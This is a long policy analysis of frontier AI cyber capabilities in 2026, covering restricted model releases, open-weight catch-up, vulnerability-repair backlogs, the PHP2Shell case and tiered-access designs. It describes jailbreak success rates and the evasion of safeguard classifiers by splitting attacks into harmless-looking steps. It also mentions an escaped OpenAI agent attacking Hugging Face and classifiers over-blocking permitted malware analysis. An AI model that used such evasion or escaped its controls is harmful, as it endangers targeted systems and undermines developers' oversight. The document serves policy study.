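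Mythos's lead over open-weight models lasted only months. In early June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI was less definite in July, when it warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot published the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5. Attackers can therefore now download a model roughly equal to Mythos 5, while some hospitals they target may still be waiting for access to Mythos 5 itself.

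The lag still matters because models' hacking ability is improving so fast. In February, AISI estimated that the ability of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the February rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. Each new closed model also starts a new period in which attackers have nothing as capable. Officials could therefore justify a series of short restrictions much more easily than one long one.

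Restrictions may themselves affect the lag. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, as the White House science adviser alleged, keeping a model from developers abroad for longer would also delay the open-weight version. The published estimates measure only when a Chinese model caught up, so the size of this effect can't be worked out from them.

Export rules exempt published software, so officials largely cannot use them to restrict open-weight models. Ending the exemption would have a limited effect, because the US government could restrict American developers but the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot would continue to publish their models.

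Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Martin reported that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker who cannot get the newest American model can therefore afford to run a weaker one many more times, which makes up for some of the difference in ability.

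Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of the best closed models of late 2026 to reach open-weight models in 2027. If it is right, today's restrictions on those models can help for at most about another year.

### How well safeguards hold

Most of the tests above leave out safeguards. CAISI and AISI, for instance, switched off the outer safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3 to measure the models' full capabilities. An attacker who signs up for Fable 5 has to get past its safeguards, and might do better with a weaker model that has none.

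The safeguards on leading American models stopped most, but not all, of the automated attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study generated hundreds of thousands of attempts from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. It covers many kinds of harm besides hacking, so it gives only a general idea of how hard it would be to get a model's help with a cyberattack.

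Developers have also put substantial resources into safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before Fable's launch. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a powerful AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

Safeguards on open-weight models are far weaker. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but testers without that interest found similar weaknesses in related models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI needed no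 jailbreak for Kimi K3.1 Pro because the model never refused. Even strong safeguards would not help much, because users can get around them by running the model on their own computers, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Safeguards on hosted models should work better against long attacks than against single questions. The newsletter mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, argued that a user might trick Fable into answering one forbidden question, but would find it much harder to go undetected through a 32-step takeover of a network. If a classifier has a 10% chance of detecting each step, independent of the others, the attacker gets through all 32 steps about 3% of the time (0.9³²). But a universal jailbreak that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it at every step, and an attacker can divide an attack into pieces that look harmless on their own.

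### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers have already used this last method. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it described as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run mostly by AI. The attackers broke complex operations into smaller tasks for Claude and automated 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The campaign took place months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a restriction on Mythos could not have prevented it. The safeguards in place at the time failed to stop a determined group.

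The campaign was one of several incidents that changed how experts describe the threat. In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular assessment by a large group of researchers, discussed AI hacking mostly as a hypothetical danger. The 2026 edition described real cases, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups, as foxphilip noted in *5 Takes on Mythos*. That edition also found stronger evidence of real harm from AI in cybersecurity than in any other field.

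There is much less evidence about whether the newest models have made attacks more common or more damaging. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, observed that announcements by AI companies had fuelled speculation about the future. Laboratory tests of models' abilities have multiplied faster than documented cases of attackers using them. The best-known cases also involve models that were already on general sale. This suggests that attackers can do a lot without the latest model, though a better one might still help them more.

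The available reports probably also miss a lot of misuse. A developer that hosts its own model can review suspicious accounts and publish what it finds, as Anthropic did, but nobody can do this for a group that runs GLM-5.3 on rented computers. If restrictions push attackers towards open-weight models, developers will report less misuse even if the number of attacks stays the same.

### States, criminals and novices

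The evidence that restrictions help is weakest for hostile states. A state can hire experts to do the steps a weaker model gets wrong, and engineers to build a harness, the software around a model that divides up a task, runs tools and retries failed steps. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who signed the open letter, argued in the Guardian that better harnesses give other models abilities similar to Mythos's (Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026)). He assumed that rival frontier models were no more than a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. A state may also steal a restricted model or get access through a front company.

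Restrictions probably hinder criminal groups for a few months. These groups have some skill and enough money to run an open-weight model thousands of times, so cost is unlikely to stop them. They also often choose poorly defended targets, which resemble AISI's simulated networks more closely than a bank or a military system does. Keeping Mythos from criminals may have prevented some break-ins while it was clearly the best model at completing attacks on such networks. Mythos's lead had largely gone by November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became free to download.

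The case for restricting access is strongest with novice attackers, who have little skill to make up for a weaker model. Mtslive judged that Mythos was much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands. This fits AISI's results, in which Mythos Preview could finish an attack on its own while GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32. A novice stuck at that point usually would not know what to try next. However, this evidence is indirect because AISI tested the models working alone. A direct test would give novices different models and compare how far they got.

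Novices are also the people least able to get past good safeguards. Withholding a model with good safeguards, such as Fable 5, therefore adds less protection than withholding Mythos 5, which would help almost anyone who could log in. The evidence supports Anthropic's April decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public much better than it supports the government's June decision to cut off Fable.

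## Can a small early group repair enough software before general release?

Keeping a model from attackers for a few weeks makes software safer only if someone uses those weeks to repair it. In 2026, early users of restricted models found flaws far faster than anyone could fix them. Some large companies repaired their own programs within weeks, but the small teams that maintain shared software fell behind, and many servers kept running old versions after fixes came out.

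### From finding a flaw to being safe from it

Repairing a flaw in a program takes five steps. Someone discovers the flaw, and someone confirms that it is real and harmful. The program's maintainers write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. They release the corrected version, and every organisation that runs the program then has to install it.

Speeding up discovery shortens the whole process by a smaller proportion, because the other steps still take just as long. Suppose discovery takes 20 days and the other four steps take 5, 14, 7 and 30 days, for a total of 76. If an AI model cuts discovery to one day, the total falls by only a quarter, to 57 days.

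Faster discovery can lengthen the wait for a fix. For example, a maintainer who can fix two flaws a week can keep up with two reports a week. If AI tools increase the reports to ten a week, 80 will be waiting after ten weeks, and the last in line will wait another 40 weeks. The maintainer should fix the worst flaws first, but has to read all 80 reports to identify them.

Releasing a fix also carries a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This can leave users little time to install the fix. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that in July, attack tools were public within hours of a security company disclosing a way to take over websites that run WordPress.

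Researchers therefore usually keep a flaw secret while maintainers work on a fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, they customarily publish the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was about a seventh of the 90 days, and the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are a third.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

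Project Glasswing began on 7 April with about 50 members. In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2026) named nine large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

By 22 May the members had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. These companies own their code and employ people to repair it, so they could act on a finding at once. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the members had fixed.

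Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including many that no outside firm had checked, and had fixed 629 of the flaws.

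In May, the same dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already open in November, even if no more arrived.

Anthropic partly explained the low count in May by noting that most reports were still within the 90-day period. That period has since ended for the older reports. Even if every fix had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those flaws would still have been open five months later. The true figure would be lower if some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, as they may have. But Anthropic said several maintainers were short of time and some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two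 weeks to fix on average.

Garrity (2026) also questioned Anthropic's numbers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. After nearly five months, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger contained only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison. If the maintainers are right about severity, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests.

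Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to totals.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented in the original group. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the new members.

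### What OpenAI's programme for defenders achieved

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders models with looser safeguards. It also offers a wider group of customers Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws and proposes repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, reported that the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had marked another 500,000 as fixed.

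These totals are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they cover customers' own code and the larger one depends on an automatic judgement. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI also said the tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws, so most of the half-million findings were probably minor.

Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw, found with GPT-5.5, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026), presumably because their attacks relied on the same flaw. If so, several people had found it independently, which is a reason to repair flaws quickly even when they seem to be secret.

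OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits set up Patch the Planet for open-source projects. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week with a project, checks what the models find and writes repairs. The first five-day sprint covered 19 projects and led to 37 accepted patches, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The table compares a later, undated count by Trail of Bits with Anthropic's figures.

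| | Anthropic, 22 May | Anthropic, 2 November | Patch the Planet, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 | 72 |
| Flaws or issues reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) | 472 (23%) |

Patch the Planet had the higher share of fixes, probably because its engineers bring repairs as well as reports. Its "issues" may include problems that are not security flaws, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. Even with this help, two-thirds of the issues still had no patch.

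### Who was missing

Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 members of its early group were at most one in a thousand of these, but they covered a much larger share of important software, because a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects everyone who installs it.

Small businesses, most hospitals and local governments mainly run programs that others wrote. A town hall can benefit from a repaired operating system without using Mythos, but someone has to install the update, and giving the operating system's maker early access doesn't provide that person.

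Early access for software makers also does nothing for code they never see. A hospital may have written its own program to copy laboratory results into patient records, and no technology company will search it for flaws. The hospital can search it with a model on general sale, and such models are already useful. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's scanning product fixed over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, mostly in their own code. The hospital misses only the flaws that the restricted model would find and the available one would not.

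OpenAI tried to reach more organisations through security firms and consultancies, which use its models on behalf of their customers. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) still conceded that "too many defenders" had no access to frontier models. A small clinic or village council that cannot afford such a firm gains nothing. In an earlier policy plan, OpenAI had argued against both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organisations.

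Volunteer maintainers may be the most important group to reach. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited by OpenAI, found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. June's open letter asked officials to give defenders their best models back, but maintainers with hundreds of unread reports need help repairing flaws more than a better way to find them.

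### The PHP repair of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October its maintainers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker without an account run code on a server. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at certain moments could leave behind half-finished data, which PHP could later treat as valid, corrupting memory. The attack worked on some common servers with the default settings.

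A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, during an outside security audit. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Each possible repair risked breaking existing programs or creating new problems, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

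The foundation had PHP scanned earlier in 2026 with Mythos, a restricted model available through early access, but it credits later reports with revealing the full danger. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August.

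*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif had worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had been on general sale since 9 July, so the discovery came 33 days after the preview ended. Calif may have had looser safeguards than ordinary customers. Still, the 13-day preview would have been too short for this repair, which took PHP's maintainers 71 days from the report to the release on 21 October, even though they made it their top priority. Pearlman writes that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

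The flaws stayed secret until the last two days. On the afternoon of 20 October, their reference numbers began to circulate online, along with a claim that they had the highest possible severity score. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which revealed more details. Early the next day Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, published it before the agreed time. This let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. The foundation brought its own release forward by a day. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation could not have released the fix sooner because it was still being packaged.

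Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) argued that the reports did not hold up and that Chainguard had made the wrong decision. The foundation examined several supposed attack programs on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. If Amazon's sighting was real, at least one attacker knew of the flaw while the defenders still thought only they did.

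Installing the new version was the next difficulty. InfoQ reported that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that they had it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. A VirusTotal analysis cited by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Only 85,000 had been on the latest version before the emergency release, and at least 758,000 ran versions so old that the PHP project no longer maintained them. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

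Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, wrote that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted" by 30 October. A few days later Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new combined attack that was doing widespread damage to servers. OffSeq, a threat-monitoring service, listed confirmed break-ins, including some through devices made by Palo Alto Networks. There is no reliable count of victims, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security profession had overreacted.

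The case gives some support to early access. A small group of defenders had ten weeks to prepare a very difficult repair, and most websites escaped the feared disaster. But the group was keeping one flaw secret, which did not require restricting anyone else's access to GPT-5.6. Katie Moussouris, the specialist who had reviewed Amazon's paper on Fable, expects many more such efforts as people use AI to examine the same basic software (Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). Each will require several companies to keep the same secret until the same hour.

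### Withholding a finding instead of a fix

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a problem that no single maintainer could repair. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

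The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

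PHP's defenders had to write their repair while keeping the flaw secret, but here the replacement already existed, so the companies could tell everyone to start moving to it without revealing what was wrong. This avoids the race that begins when attackers can study a fix. It also lets hospitals and small firms start at the same time as the largest banks, although they may not know which of their systems to change first.

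Moving to the new methods will take far longer than installing one update, because websites, payment terminals and other devices all have to support them. If the weakness affects encryption, anyone who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them later, even after the switch. Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the discovery. Two companies had already made similar discoveries separately, so a third may soon follow. The announcement also gives others a reason to look for the weakness.

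### An illustrative head-start model

A simple mathematical model with assumed numbers can compare a longer wait with a larger early group. The early users get the new AI model on day 0, and everyone else gets it after W days. Attackers obtain an equal tool elsewhere after L days, or use the new AI model on general release if that comes first. The early users maintain a share s of all important software and repair that share at a steady pace that would take R days to finish.

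When attackers catch up, the early users will have repaired this share of important software:

protected share = s × min(W, L) ÷ R, but never more than s.

Suppose the early users cover 20% of important software and need 60 days to repair it, and attackers catch up after 150 days, roughly the lag between Mythos 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 13-day restriction would then protect about 4% of important software (20% × 13 ÷ 60). The table changes one assumption at a time.

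| Assumptions | 13 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: s = 20%, R = 60, L = 150 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Wider group: s = 60% | 13% | 30% | 60% |
| Faster repairs: R = 30 | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Attackers catch up sooner: L = 20 | 4% | 7% | 7% |

Starting from a 30-day restriction, tripling the group's coverage raises protection from 10% to 30%. Tripling the wait raises it only to 20%, because the original group finishes its repairs on day 60 and the last 30 days add no protection. Before day 60, doubling the coverage and doubling the wait are equally effective. Widening the group is therefore better once the early users have finished their repairs or attackers have their own tool. It is often better before then too, since a longer wait harms everyone still excluded.

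Doubling the speed of repairs allows as many fixes before general release as doubling a 13-day wait, without delaying anyone's access. Funding engineers to help maintainers, as in Patch the Planet, may therefore protect more software than a longer restriction would.

The model's assumption of steady progress suits a long list of small flaws, but a single large repair such as PHP's protects nobody until it is finished. Counting from Calif's report, windows of 13 and 30 days would have ended before the fix was ready, while 90 days would have been enough to release it. If half of all users never install a fix, every figure in the table should be halved.

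Other assumptions make waiting look more useful than it is. The model assumes that general release gives attackers the new tool's full abilities, although safeguards would prevent some misuse. It also leaves out the repairs that excluded defenders make with older AI models.

A larger group is more likely to leak the model. Suppose 50 organisations cover 20% of important software and 200 cover 60%, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model during a 30-day restriction. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% for the smaller group and 18% for the larger one. Even if any leak destroyed all the benefit, the larger group would protect 25% of important software on average, compared with 9.5% for the smaller one. The smaller group would do better only if each organisation had more than about a 0.7% chance of leaking the model.

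## Ways to supervise releases at a lower cost to users

Both June restrictions covered whole models, so they kept out people who wanted help with accounting or biology as well as people who wanted to attack a network. Developers have tried to give everyone most of a model's abilities and reserve the dangerous ones for users they have vetted. Other proposals would limit how long officials can hold a model back, or require them to explain why.

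### Where the ideas came from

As early as 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in successive versions because it feared disinformation. RUSI quotes OpenAI's aim of giving "people time to assess the properties of these models" after each stage.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep powerful models on their own computers and let people use them only through a controlled interface. The developer could then choose who used a model and for what, and could change the rules later. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied a similar idea, "differential access", to cybersecurity. It recommended giving defenders better tools than attackers can get, with wide access to low-risk tools and tight limits on the most dangerous ones.

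Events in 2026 supported Shevlane's point about control. Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5, it could turn the model off in an evening and add a new classifier within three weeks. But the same control made the June directive effective, since a single letter to the company cut off users worldwide. Differential access was harder to carry out, partly because developers had to work out which users were defenders.

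### A safeguarded version for everyone and a fuller one for vetted users

In this design, the developer trains one model and offers it at two or more levels of access. Everyone gets the version with the strongest safeguards. People who need the riskier functions apply for them, and the developer checks who they are and monitors what they do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two levels of one model, and OpenAI had already offered GPT-5.5 at three levels in May.

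OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels on a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The task was to write an exploit so that a defender could confirm a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer alternatives, such as a program that checks version numbers. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote a program to attack a live website. It is meant for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems with its permission. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable.

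Most business customers would have little reason to object, because general release can go ahead at once. But security workers outside the programme have to confirm repairs by hand or with another model. The design also gives AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

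The design fails if a jailbreak turns the public version into the fuller one, as officials feared with Fable. An attacker might also steal a vetted user's account, so OpenAI requires logins that resist phishing. Vetting stops being useful once attackers can get a similar tool with weak safeguards. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests.

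### Identity checks and the people they leave out

In October, Anthropic divided its programme for verified security workers into three levels and included Mythos models in all of them. The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
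| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in each review |

Individual applicants provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Most users must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse.

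The change opened Mythos models to far more people. In June only about 200 organisations could use one, but a volunteer maintainer with a paid subscription can now apply and expect an answer in two days. This partly addresses the concern of Katie Moussouris, who had predicted that most organisations that needed AI's help would never qualify for Mythos.

Independent researchers still cannot get the two higher levels. A freelancer who tests clients' networks would have to apply as a firm. A testing firm can qualify with a credential such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without such a credential, it needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, which rules out a one-person firm. Work for clients also requires a separate approval, which takes about another week. Researchers who work under pseudonyms may be unwilling to send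 a passport.

Foreign applicants face further uncertainty. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are more precise than the June directive's blanket rule on nationality, but an applicant has little control over the laws of its own country.

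Even an accurate check can turn away many more defenders than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of the defenders would admit 10 attackers and refuse 495 defenders. A stricter check might admit only 5 attackers, but if it refused 10% of the defenders, it would keep out another 495 of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attacker could do, which is a good reason to have stricter checks for exploit development than for reading logs.

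### Blocking particular abilities

A developer can also restrict particular kinds of request and leave the rest of the model open to everyone. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It sorts requests related to hacking into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic planned to block these until it had better ways to limit them to trustworthy users.
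- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these but still blocked a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, installing patches and responding to an attack. The classifiers should allow these.

The list applies regardless of who the user is, so this approach avoids the objections to a nationality rule. It also doesn't affect most business work. The June directive, by comparison, was a response to what Fable could do to a web browser, but it also stopped a lawyer from using the model to draft a contract.

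Anthropic's rule on finding flaws is harder on defenders. The company wants Fable to find a flaw if other widely available models could find it too, but not if only Fable could. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid helping attackers do anything new, but it also means that an ordinary defender who searches for flaws with Fable gains little over using an older model. The rule is also difficult to apply, because a classifier has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone knows what the flaw is.

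Classifiers have also blocked work that developers meant to allow. Anthropic's July list included taking malware apart as a benign use, but by October the company was telling ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

When an escaped OpenAI model attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the site's staff wanted an AI model to analyse data from the attack, but leading American models refused the request. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026). Co-founder Clément Delangue wrote that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", needed more powerful models without restrictions. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that other security researchers were also leaving American models for open ones.

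Vetted access might have helped Hugging Face, but only if the company had joined before the attack. Even a two-day wait is too long when an attacker is already inside a company's systems. Developers could reduce this problem by continuing to approve organisations in advance and by keeping a faster route open for emergencies.

### Giving users the results without the model

Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to use Mythos 5 to check their code for flaws without direct access to the model. A customer selects a codebase in a product called Claude Security, and Mythos 5 scans it and lists each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested repair. A person must approve every repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model, and that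 the product gives them no way to ask it for an exploit.

Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their products. A small hospital that already pays one of these companies could benefit from the model without passing a check itself. Software maintainers may gain more from the $35 million in credits Anthropic set aside for organisations that repair open-source software, since many lack the people to deal with the flaws AI has already found.

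Receiving only the results suits a hospital that wants safer software, but is of little use to a penetration tester who needs to try different attacks. It also carries some risk, because a list of flaws helps attackers too. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could copy an open-source program and submit it as their own. The attacker would still have to write the exploit, perhaps with a weaker model.

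### A deadline after which release goes ahead

Under a fixed time limit, officials would have a set period to test the model, starting when the developer gives them the model and its test results. If they have not made a written finding of danger by the end of that period, the developer could release the model.

Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day limit on the government's early access but no limit on the trusted partners' stage. Under Rasser's stricter proposal, a new agency would have 30 days to review each model before release, mostly while the developer was doing its own tests. If someone later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary restriction. It would have to explain the restriction in writing within 30 days, or the restriction would lapse.

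Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would have to check only one claim about a model it had already tested. After Amazon's call on the evening of 11 June, officials would have had until the evening of 14 June to find out whether other models could do the same.

A 30-day limit would not have shortened either of the June restrictions, which lasted 13 and 19 days. It would mainly have helped customers plan. In June, Anthropic's customers had to consider that Fable might stay offline until January. With a limit, they would have known the date by which officials had to justify the restriction or end it.

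A deadline can also make delays longer. Officials who would have finished in a week may take the full month because they are allowed to, or make a cautious finding on the last day to avoid blame. A developer could hold back awkward results until officials had no time to examine them. If officials can pause the deadline whenever they want more information, it does little to limit delays.

### Early access for allied testers

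Under this design, the developer gives the model to American officials and an allied institute at the same time. Both teams test it, report what they find to the developer and check the fixes before release. If each team needs 30 days, testing in parallel saves a month compared with having the British start after the Americans finish.

Britain's AI Security Institute had worked this way until the White House's request in September. The October reversal restored its access but did not guarantee it. Rasser proposes that countries formally recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests and, much later, align their export controls. He suggests starting with an existing network of ten governments and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

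Such an agreement would answer the British government's objection and could save developers from repeating the same tests in several countries. A software company in Leeds would gain nothing directly, because only its government's testers would get access. The agreement could fail if a partner leaked a model or the US government withdrew its consent again. American officials may also be reluctant to accept another country's judgement that a model is safe.

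### Published criteria, written reasons and appeals

The designs above determine who can use a model, but most let officials decide in private. Several proposals would change how officials make these decisions.

Officials could publish the criteria for covering a model but keep the test itself secret, as in a driving test, where learners know the rules of the road but not the route. The government might announce, for example, that the rules cover any model that can take over a small company network without human help, and keep the design of its test networks classified. A developer could then build its own networks and estimate months ahead whether its model would be covered. This would meet much of what the coalition of 28 signatories asked for in September, as well as the open letter's call for transparent rules. The criteria would need regular revision, though, because a threshold that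 only the best models meet this year may cover dozens next year.

With written reasons, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to fix, and outside experts could have checked them. Rasser wants every finding to include an unclassified version. Officials could still defeat the purpose by classifying everything important and publishing only a few vague sentences.

An appeal has to be fast, because a court that takes six months to rule cannot help a developer whose model is offline for three weeks. The developer may also decide not to appeal, since it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model. If only developers could appeal, their customers would be left out, though they may have more to lose from a long shutdown.

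RUSI asks what recourse AI companies' own access programmes offer people who end up "on the wrong side of the line". Anthropic publishes its criteria and lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, but the company itself also decides on the new application.

### Independent testing and a common scale

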